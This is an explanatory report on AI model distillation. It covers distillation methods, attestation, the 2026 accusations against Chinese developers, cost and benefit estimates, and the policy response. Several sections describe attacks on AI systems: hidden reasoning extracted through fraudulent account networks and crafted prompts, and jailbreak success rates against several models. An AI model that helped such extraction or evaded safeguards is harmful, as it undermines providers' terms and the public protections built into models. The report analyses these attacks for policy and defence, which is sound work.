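# Distillation of frontier AI models: why developers fear it, and attestation as a response

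## How distillation works and what an attestation can show

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and it gains a good part of the teacher's ability for much less than that ability cost to develop. AI companies routinely distil their own models but object when competitors distil them. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported Chinese firms distilling their models, and that Anthropic's account of campaigns against its Claude models is the most detailed.

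These companies sell their models' outputs, so anyone who pays for access to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) receives text that could train another model. Providers have responded by blocking accounts, hiding part of what their models write and altering answers. Others propose attestation, which provides signed statements about where an output, a dataset or a model came from, in a form outsiders can check.

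### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The reader sees only the chosen token, but the probabilities of the other tokens also contain information.

The method that gave distillation its name is based on that observation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) built on earlier work that *KDFP* (2026), a recent paper on distillation, traces to Bucilua and colleagues in 2006. In its example, an image classifier shown a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but one many times larger than it assigns to "carrot". The ratios among the wrong answers' probabilities show how the classifier generalises, and a bare label ("BMW") omits them.

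So the student trains on the whole distribution. Both models turn their scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ flattens them, so that very small ones grow large enough to affect training. Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct answer (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest). The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is then

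$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},q^{(T)}\big) + \alpha\,H\big(y,q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

The first term measures how badly the student matches the teacher at the raised temperature. The second measures how badly the student predicts the correct answer at $T=1$, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight $\alpha$ on this term. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the student roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ corrects for this.

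Suppose the text so far is "The dog chased the", and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's score | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 2 | 0.576 |
| squirrel | 4 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0 | 0.212 |
| theorem | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.212 |

At $T=2$ the mismatch $H(p,q)$ is 0.846. Even if the student matched the teacher perfectly, it would be 0.714, because the teacher itself is uncertain. If the correct word is "cat" and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the full loss is $0.9 \times 4 \times 0.846 + 0.1 \times 0.240$, or about 3.07. The direction of the correction matters more than the total loss. Training on the word "cat" alone would lower the student's scores for "squirrel" and "theorem" by equal amounts, whereas training on the teacher's probabilities raises "squirrel" and lowers only "theorem".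 The student therefore learns from a single example that dogs also chase squirrels.

On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. Training the small network to also match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, cut its errors to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted one number, its bias against answering "3", the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

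### Training on text the teacher wrote

An outsider rarely gets those probabilities. Researchers call distillation "white-box" when the student's developer can see inside the teacher and "black-box" when the developer has only its text. For the black-box case, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard recipe as plain imitation. The developer writes prompts, sends them to the teacher, collects the responses and trains the student to predict those responses token by token. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this from a 2016 method by Kim and Rush, who wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over entire passages. Nobody can sum over every possible passage, so they used one passage $\hat u$ that the teacher rates as likely:

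$$L = -\sum_j \log p(\hat u_j \mid s, \hat u_{<j})$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $p$ is now the student's probability, and each term penalizes the student for assigning low probability to the teacher's next token.

In the three-word example, this student gets only "cat". A developer can recover some of the lost information by sending the same prompt many times. A hundred requests will return "cat" about 88 times and "squirrel" about 12, which roughly reproduces the teacher's distribution. This is one reason the number of exchanges matters so much in disputes over distillation. The datasets have grown accordingly. By Lambert's figures, Alpaca, an early set of teacher-written answers from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens of training text, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has over a million samples and about 10 billion tokens. Imitating text also has a practical advantage over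 matching probabilities, which often requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

The data an outsider can collect from a model depends on its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests and receives answers. The API always returns text and sometimes returns probabilities too. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, describes an option that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities. But this option is disappearing from the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must remove it from their requests whenever the model reasons before answering, and they cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

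The remaining item is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, a long intermediate text that current models write before the final answer. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that companies typically obscure the full trace from users, and that some users write prompts designed to draw it out.

### Answers, reasoning and grades

A developer can use a teacher's outputs in three ways, which differ in what they require from the API and how much they seem to help.

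The simplest method of distillation is to imitate answers. The student model trains on pairs of prompts and responses, and learns the form of a good answer along with some of its content.

Training on reasoning traces also shows the student model the intermediate steps. The final answer to a hard mathematics problem may be one number, from which the model learns very little, while the trace may show the method over thousands of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly with its own model, R1. It used ordinary fine-tuning to train compact versions of two other model families, Qwen and Llama, on R1's traces, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

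In grading, the student writes several answers to a prompt and the teacher scores each one, often against a rubric (a list of criteria for that prompt). Reinforcement learning then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method corrects the student's own mistakes. A student that has only imitated a teacher's text has not been trained to recover from an error, and one bad token can lead to more. Lambert cites an older analysis of imitation learning in which the accumulated error can grow with the square of the text's length. Correcting the student on its own attempts can reduce that growth to be proportional to the length. Lambert treats this result as an analogy for language models rather than a guarantee.

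How detailed the grades can be also depends on access. A company that owns the teacher can compare the two models' probabilities and grade every token the student writes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* likens this to a chess engine marking each move as brilliant or a blunder. An outsider has only the teacher's text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this harder problem, in which the developer must recover useful guidance from that text and apply it to whatever the student currently writes.

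This difference probably explains why opinions diverge on how much grading contributes. Hugging Face describes token-by-token grading as the method most frontier developers converged on in 2026, and reports that the makers of Qwen3 got better results from it than from reinforcement learning, with about a tenth of the computing time. Those developers own the teacher models they use. For outsiders, Lambert argues in a separate note, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the reasoning traces used early in training are the part of distillation that matters, and that using a closed model to grade during reinforcement learning would be expensive and wouldn't improve performance much. This is an informed practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but if it is right, providers have more reason to protect the traces than anything else.

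### When distillation is unauthorised

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner points out. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for V4 and then distilled them into one. OpenAI offers customers a distillation product. Academics distil commercial models for research, and companies largely accept this as long as the researchers are not building a commercial rival.

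Permission separates these cases from the disputed ones. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence to an open model. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms set by the teacher's provider, which generally forbid using outputs to build a competing model. Companies and agencies also call this adversarial distillation or a distillation attack. Toner describes the breach as a contractual violation, distinct from stealing a model, which would mean copying its weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. Distillation cannot give a competitor the weights, but it can let them speed up or skip certain phases of development.

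The boundary is unclear in practice. Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2 that are partly distilled from closed ones, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that providers have seldom enforced these terms. Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." Lambert would keep the word "distillation" for the technique and call the disputed conduct jailbreaking or abuse, because it involves false identities and tricks to extract hidden reasoning. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of a double standard for calling it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing and an attack when Chinese companies train on American outputs.

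Lambert's hardest case is a chain of models. A developer uses a GPT model to produce a first batch of data, trains a small document-reading model on it, uses that model to convert a large number of PDFs into clean text, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. The training mathematics cannot show whether the last model is distilled from GPT, since the loss is the same with or without permission. Answering that requires the model's provenance, meaning where its data came from and what each party did to that data.

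### From a claim to a checked signature

An attestation is a way to record such a history. It starts with a claim and a signer. For example, a fictional testing firm, Alder, might evaluate a developer's model and write, "The model file with hash 7c1e… scored 71 out of 100 on the Birch test on 3 November 2026."

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and any change to the file produces an unrelated hash. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes those characters to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Alder's claim therefore refers to one exact set of weights. The claim is also text, so it has its own hash.

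To sign, Alder needs a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. In a toy example of the RSA system, the public key is the pair of numbers 3233 and 17, and the private key is 2753. Suppose the hash of Alder's claim, shortened for the example, is 2790. Alder raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides the result by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 65. This remainder is the signature, which Alder publishes with the claim.

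The checker can be anyone: a customer, a regulator, a rival. The checker

1. hashes the claim as received, and gets 2790;
2. raises the signature, 65, to the public power 17, divides by 3233, and gets the remainder 2790;
3. compares the two numbers, which match.

Now let the developer change "71" to "91" before passing the claim on. The altered text has a different hash, say 1044, while the signature still yields 2790, and the check fails. The developer cannot make a fresh signature without the private key. (With numbers this small anyone could work the key out, by factoring 3233 into 61 × 53. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.)

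A successful check shows that someone with Alder's private key signed this claim and that nobody has altered it since. To conclude that the signer was Alder, the checker also needs good reason to think that the public key is Alder's and that nobody else has copied the private one. The check doesn't show that the model deserved its 71. It would still succeed if Alder had graded carelessly or lied, or if the developer had trained the model on the test's answers. The developer might also serve customers a different model from the one Alder tested. The hash would reveal the switch to anyone who has the served file, but customers who use the model through an API don't have it.

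A developer could sign the statement "We trained this model on no other company's outputs", which is the claim that matters most in disputes over distillation, and the signature would verify even if the statement were false. Signing does put the developer on record, which makes the statement hard to disown if evidence turns up later. A missing signature proves little, because a signature is separate from the text it accompanies and anyone can delete it. A watermark can't be deleted this way because it is a statistical pattern in the wording itself.

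## The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, and why developers worry

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude against its terms. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for nearly four-fifths of the traffic, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

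| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What tied the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
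| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Synchronised accounts with shared payment methods, and metadata that led to individual researchers |

"Agentic" skills are those a model needs to work through a long task by itself, running code and using other software as it goes.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The three companies therefore went through resellers, unofficial services that pass customers' requests to a model. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary use.

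Individual prompts also looked ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Anthropic recognised distillation when tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other prompts were more distinctive. DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them, which produced reasoning traces to train on. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning traces. The companies also used Claude to write the thousands of practice tasks that reinforcement learning requires, which doesn't involve imitating Claude.

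Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that can switch models that fast has probably made distillation a routine part of its work.

Anthropic attributes each campaign with "high confidence", and says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But it didn't publish the logs or metadata, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The traffic also shows only what the three companies asked for, so Anthropic had to infer how they used the answers from patterns in the prompts and, for MiniMax, from the timing of its releases.

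OpenAI and Google had made their own disclosures eleven days earlier, on 12 February. In a memo to a US House of Representatives committee that deals with competition with China, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The News published as *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI objected in the memo to "imitation frontier AI models", as quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

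Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. One instruction required Gemini to think in the user's language. Google concluded from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any. Toner's testimony lists Google among the companies that caught Chinese firms, which goes further than Google's own report. DeepSeek therefore faced accusations from two American developers, while the case against Moonshot and MiniMax rested on Anthropic's account.

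### What the answers cost

A rough calculation shows why buying answers is attractive. If each of 16 million answers was 2,000 tokens long, Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens, and the prompts cost nothing, the answers would total 32 billion tokens and cost $480,000.

The length of an answer is the weakest of these assumptions. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for coding agents that work in many steps. That gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, or $2.25 million to $6 million at the same price. These cost estimates are probably too high, because much of an agent's exchange is text that the model reads, and providers usually charge less for reading than for writing. A price of $25 per million tokens would raise every cost estimate by two-thirds, and a reseller's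 discount would lower them.

Developing a frontier model costs far more. Toner puts the cost of training one at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a projection that a training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Developers also do a great deal of research before the final training run, including experiments that fail. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

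The $480,000 is about half of one per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run. But this comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because a company that buys answers still has to train a model, which requires a base model, chips, engineers and its own reinforcement learning. The value of the answers depends on how much of that work they replace.

### How much distillation helps

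Lambert judges from Anthropic's figures that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were a small experiment, probably by a small team, and would have a negligible effect on its next model. Lambert thinks the 150 to 400 billion tokens that MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve post-training, the later stage of development that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. Lambert's own team fine-tuned its open model Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers ten times as much reasonable. But volume is a crude measure, since researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's outputs makes the student model worse. Overall, Lambert thinks distillation from Claude was not a crucial factor in these companies' post-training.

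CNAS uses the same estimate to argue that the gain was large. It says that even divided among the three companies, the tokens exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But an equal third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is only 8 to 21 times as many. The shares were also very unequal. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

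*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how much compute distillation saves. It starts from the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, distillation gave results that would otherwise have needed several times as much pretraining compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figure was hundreds of times or more. Epoch AI is wary of this gap because it suggests that distillation can raise scores on one kind of problem without raising general ability. There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case.

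A student model's size also limits how much it can learn. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing a company needs several-fold but probably not tenfold. Tenfold matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. A company with a tenth of a rival's computing power that used it four times as efficiently would have the equivalent of 40% of the rival's.

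Sceptics put the gain from distillation lower, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an American AI company that itself trains on other models' outputs. Beren says the large improvements now come from having a model attempt problems that a program can check and learn from its own successes. Another model's text is little use at that stage. It helps earlier, by making the student good enough to solve some problems at all, but even then a developer can do without it by sampling many attempts from its own model and training on the correct ones. DeepSeek reported in its original R1 paper that a model learned to reason with no such head start, though less efficiently and with somewhat odd results. Beren argues that the harder work is building varied problems that a model can't cheat on and checkers that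 grade reliably, which a company must still do however many of Claude's answers it collects.

Lambert later added that distillation is contributing less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. It still helps most when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Developers of open models have also found that a smaller model is often a better teacher than the strongest one.

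CNAS replies that MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek are capable firms in a highly competitive market, and that pursuing distillation on this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't pay. The cost calculation weakens this argument, since a well-funded company might spend a few million dollars for a modest gain. MiniMax's quick change of teacher model is better evidence that it valued the data. CNAS also points out that China has a less developed industry for supplying expert-written training data, which suggests that its AI companies rely on American models instead. Beren and the investor Kevin Xu both answer that such an industry would grow if companies needed it. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Xu expects that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large technology firms with their own data.

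A developer could measure how much distillation helps by training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the results. CNAS notes that nobody outside the companies has the base model or the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Toner told the Senate that public information does not show how important distillation is, but that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. That is a fair reading of the estimates. The saving is real and might be several-fold, but the student's developer must still do the training.

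### Lost return on research

Developers' commercial complaint is that distillers can sell the results of research they didn't pay for. Anthropic writes that competitors can acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". Wildeford explains in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that American companies must earn back billions through subscriptions and API fees, while a distiller with lower costs can charge very little or give its model away.

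A developer's main protection is its lead over competitors. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. If customers pay mainly for the best model available, a developer earns most of its return before competitors catch up. Distillation hurts the developer by shortening that period, though so far the gap has not closed.

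Low prices are a separate threat, and the evidence on them is mixed. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average. But downloads of DeepSeek's free models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Developers still sell API access to their models, which suggests that they find the loss tolerable. Lambert observes that a company that considered its outputs too valuable to expose could stop selling API access and offer its best models only inside its own products, but he expects no leading developer to do so soon. IAPS warns that distillation could weaken the incentive to invest in frontier research, which would affect more people than shareholders, but it gives no evidence that this has begun. Google says the risk falls on developers and service providers, and typically not on average users.

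### Capabilities without safeguards

Anthropic's second reason for concern is the danger to the public. American developers train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum says only that copiers may reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures.

Distillation could plausibly produce a model without the 
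teacher model's safeguards. A company that wants good code from the teacher has little reason to collect its refusals as well. Providers also run filters outside the model that inspect prompts and answers, and training on outputs can't copy those filters. Testers can measure whether the accused companies' models lack safeguards.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation supports Anthropic. Under a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. *ForesightSafety Bench*, a set of safety tests from February 2026, reports better results for newer models.

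| Model | Without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

Two of the three models in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) almost always behaved safely when nobody attacked them, so they do have some safeguards. The rates are much lower than CAISI's 94%, but the two evaluations used different models and attacks. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models for severe risks, and Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking scored best overall but worst on manipulation.

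There are fewer published tests of MiniMax's models, although MiniMax collected the most from Claude. The testing firm Holistic AI compared MiniMax M2 with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and its testers still had questions about whether these models were safe for organisations to use, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, did not refuse offensive hacking tasks in government tests.

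These results support a weaker claim than Anthropic's: the accused companies' models have safeguards, but these often fail under attack. The results don't show that distillation is the cause. V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale differ enormously despite coming from the same company, which suggests that a developer's own training choices matter a lot. DeepSeek also took the least from Claude yet had the worst result in CAISI's comparison, although OpenAI's accusations mean that it may have distilled other models too.

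Publishing a model's weights weakens its safeguards whether or not the company has distilled anything. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, makes this point about GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that resisted jailbreaks better than others the agency had tested. Distillation makes the problem worse to the extent that it makes open models more capable.

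### Weakened export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to preserve its lead in AI. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese companies close the gap by other means, and that observers then mistake the companies' progress for proof that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. Together, these claims imply that distillation only partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

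Distillation might weaken export controls in two ways. First, the American provider's chips do some of the computation. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, and much easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. This saving was small for the disclosed campaigns, because if all the answers cost $6 million or less at retail, they represent a trivial amount of chip time compared with the budgets of frontier developers. Second, each answer carries some of the benefit of Anthropic's research, so the student model's developer can skip experiments it would otherwise have to run. Epoch AI's several-fold estimate covers this kind of saving in training, and if it is right, the effect on export controls is substantial. CNAS adds that the providers detected and disclosed only part of the traffic, and that once one Chinese company has absorbed a capability, others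 can distil it from that company's model.

Some of Chinese companies' progress also comes from chips they already own. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that DeepSeek used 2.8 million hours of computing time on H800 chips to train its V3 base model. American rules allowed companies to sell those chips to China for a few months in 2023. Lambert concludes that restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop distillation, which he thinks is almost impossible to prevent completely. Xu has suggested that some distillation may serve American interests, because companies that rely on it may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead.

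Much of the case for controls concerns military use, and the evidence that China's armed forces want these models is fairly strong. IAPS cites an analysis of over 9,000 requests for proposals from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, which found that the military was seeking AI systems, including DeepSeek's. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that distilled models are being used or proposed for surveillance, military and cyber operations. Neither finding shows how much the answers taken from Claude improved any of these systems, because measuring that would require the same missing experiment.

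### The charge of double standards

Many people mocked Anthropic's announcement as hypocritical. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works at around $3,000 each. Anthropic also faced a case over collecting text from Reddit. OpenAI had faced the same charge of hypocrisy after DeepSeek's rise, for example in Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*.

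American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, then train models on the results. Beren calls this distilling from humans, and sees Chinese developers as doing the same thing one step later because models are cheaper than experts. The techniques are similar, but the experts agreed to supply training data and Anthropic did not.

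Developers can also reply that the Chinese companies did more than read what others had published, because they used false accounts and tried to extract hidden reasoning. This makes their conduct different from collecting public web pages, but less clearly different from downloading pirated books, for which Anthropic ended up paying.

The charge of hypocrisy applies more to some of the developers' reasons than to others. How Anthropic obtained its own training data doesn't change whether a distilled model will help with a cyberattack, or how distillation affects export controls. But the complaint about lost returns is partly an appeal to fairness, so Klaassen's objection about fair use has force against it, particularly when a company calls distillation theft, as Google does.

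American companies also distil one another's models. Musk's admission about xAI is one example, and Interconnects says that most startups and smaller research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. It also points to Nvidia, whose Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese open models, though this is weaker evidence of a double standard than xAI's case if the Chinese models' licences permit distillation. Epoch AI notes that large developers can learn from open models, just as smaller developers learn from large ones. A policy centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign against distillation as a sign of unease about China's progress, particularly its open models.

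CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. This excludes American cases such as xAI's use of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's commercial loss doesn't depend on the copier's nationality. The definition fits an argument about national security, but it can't support the broader claim that distilling a competitor's model is theft.

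## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the United States government's response

In April 2026 a White House memorandum by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused unnamed entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports the administration's claim that Moonshot used Fable's outputs to develop its new model, Kimi K3.

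Moonshot had released K3 five days earlier. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the first open model to top Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on web programming. *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (胡, 2026), a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that within hours of Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese distillers with sanctions and the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to export to companies on that list.

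Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disputed this. The two accusations are partly competing explanations of K3's performance, because the more computing power Moonshot had, the less distillation is needed to explain that performance.

Moonshot had denied the rumours a day before Kratsios's post. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, quotes Huang Zhenxin, head of Moonshot's enterprise business, who credited K3's gains to an original architecture. Huang said a new training algorithm got as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as older methods would from 40 trillion. Moonshot says K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2. Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised Moonshot for releasing K3 openly, but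 accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance.

These advances make it unlikely that Claude's answers explain most of K3's ability. Moonshot may still have trained on them, since a developer can train any architecture on another model's text.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, argued from the timing instead. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic boast that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. He counted from Fable's 1 July release to 15 July, the date he gave for K3's launch. K3 came out on 17 July, and the 1 July release was Fable's second. Anthropic had first released Fable about three weeks earlier (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off access from 12 June over export-control concerns (The News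 International, 2026, *Fable 5 returns*). Moonshot could therefore have collected answers for a few days in June and about two weeks in July.

Pretraining a model of K3's size takes far longer than that, but fine-tuning on a teacher's text comes late in development and can be quick. Suppose Moonshot collected a million exchanges in two weeks, or about 50 a minute. With 20,000 accounts, the size of the reseller network Anthropic described in February, it would have needed fewer than four exchanges per account per day. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot would have had 10 to 25 billion tokens, roughly what Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3. It would still have had to filter the text, train on it and test the result before launch. So Moonshot can't have pretrained K3 on Fable's answers, but fine-tuning on them could have improved the model.

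### The joint advisory of 8 September

In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI extended the accusation to six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop models.

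| Company | Period alleged | Teachers | What the outputs helped develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 models | Step 4 |
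| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

The agencies also say that Chinese developers buy access from resellers known as "transfer stations" and buy premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams. A subscription has a fixed price up to a usage limit, so a pool of accounts used near their limits can be much cheaper than paying per token through the API. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that StepFun balanced its requests across a pool of employees' accounts. When a provider blocks one route, software moves the traffic to another, and other software checks the answers for signs of tampering by the provider.

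The agencies therefore advise providers to look for accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, to share what they find with one another and with cloud companies, and to alter answers to suspected distillers.

China's government rejected the accusations within a day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress in AI to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

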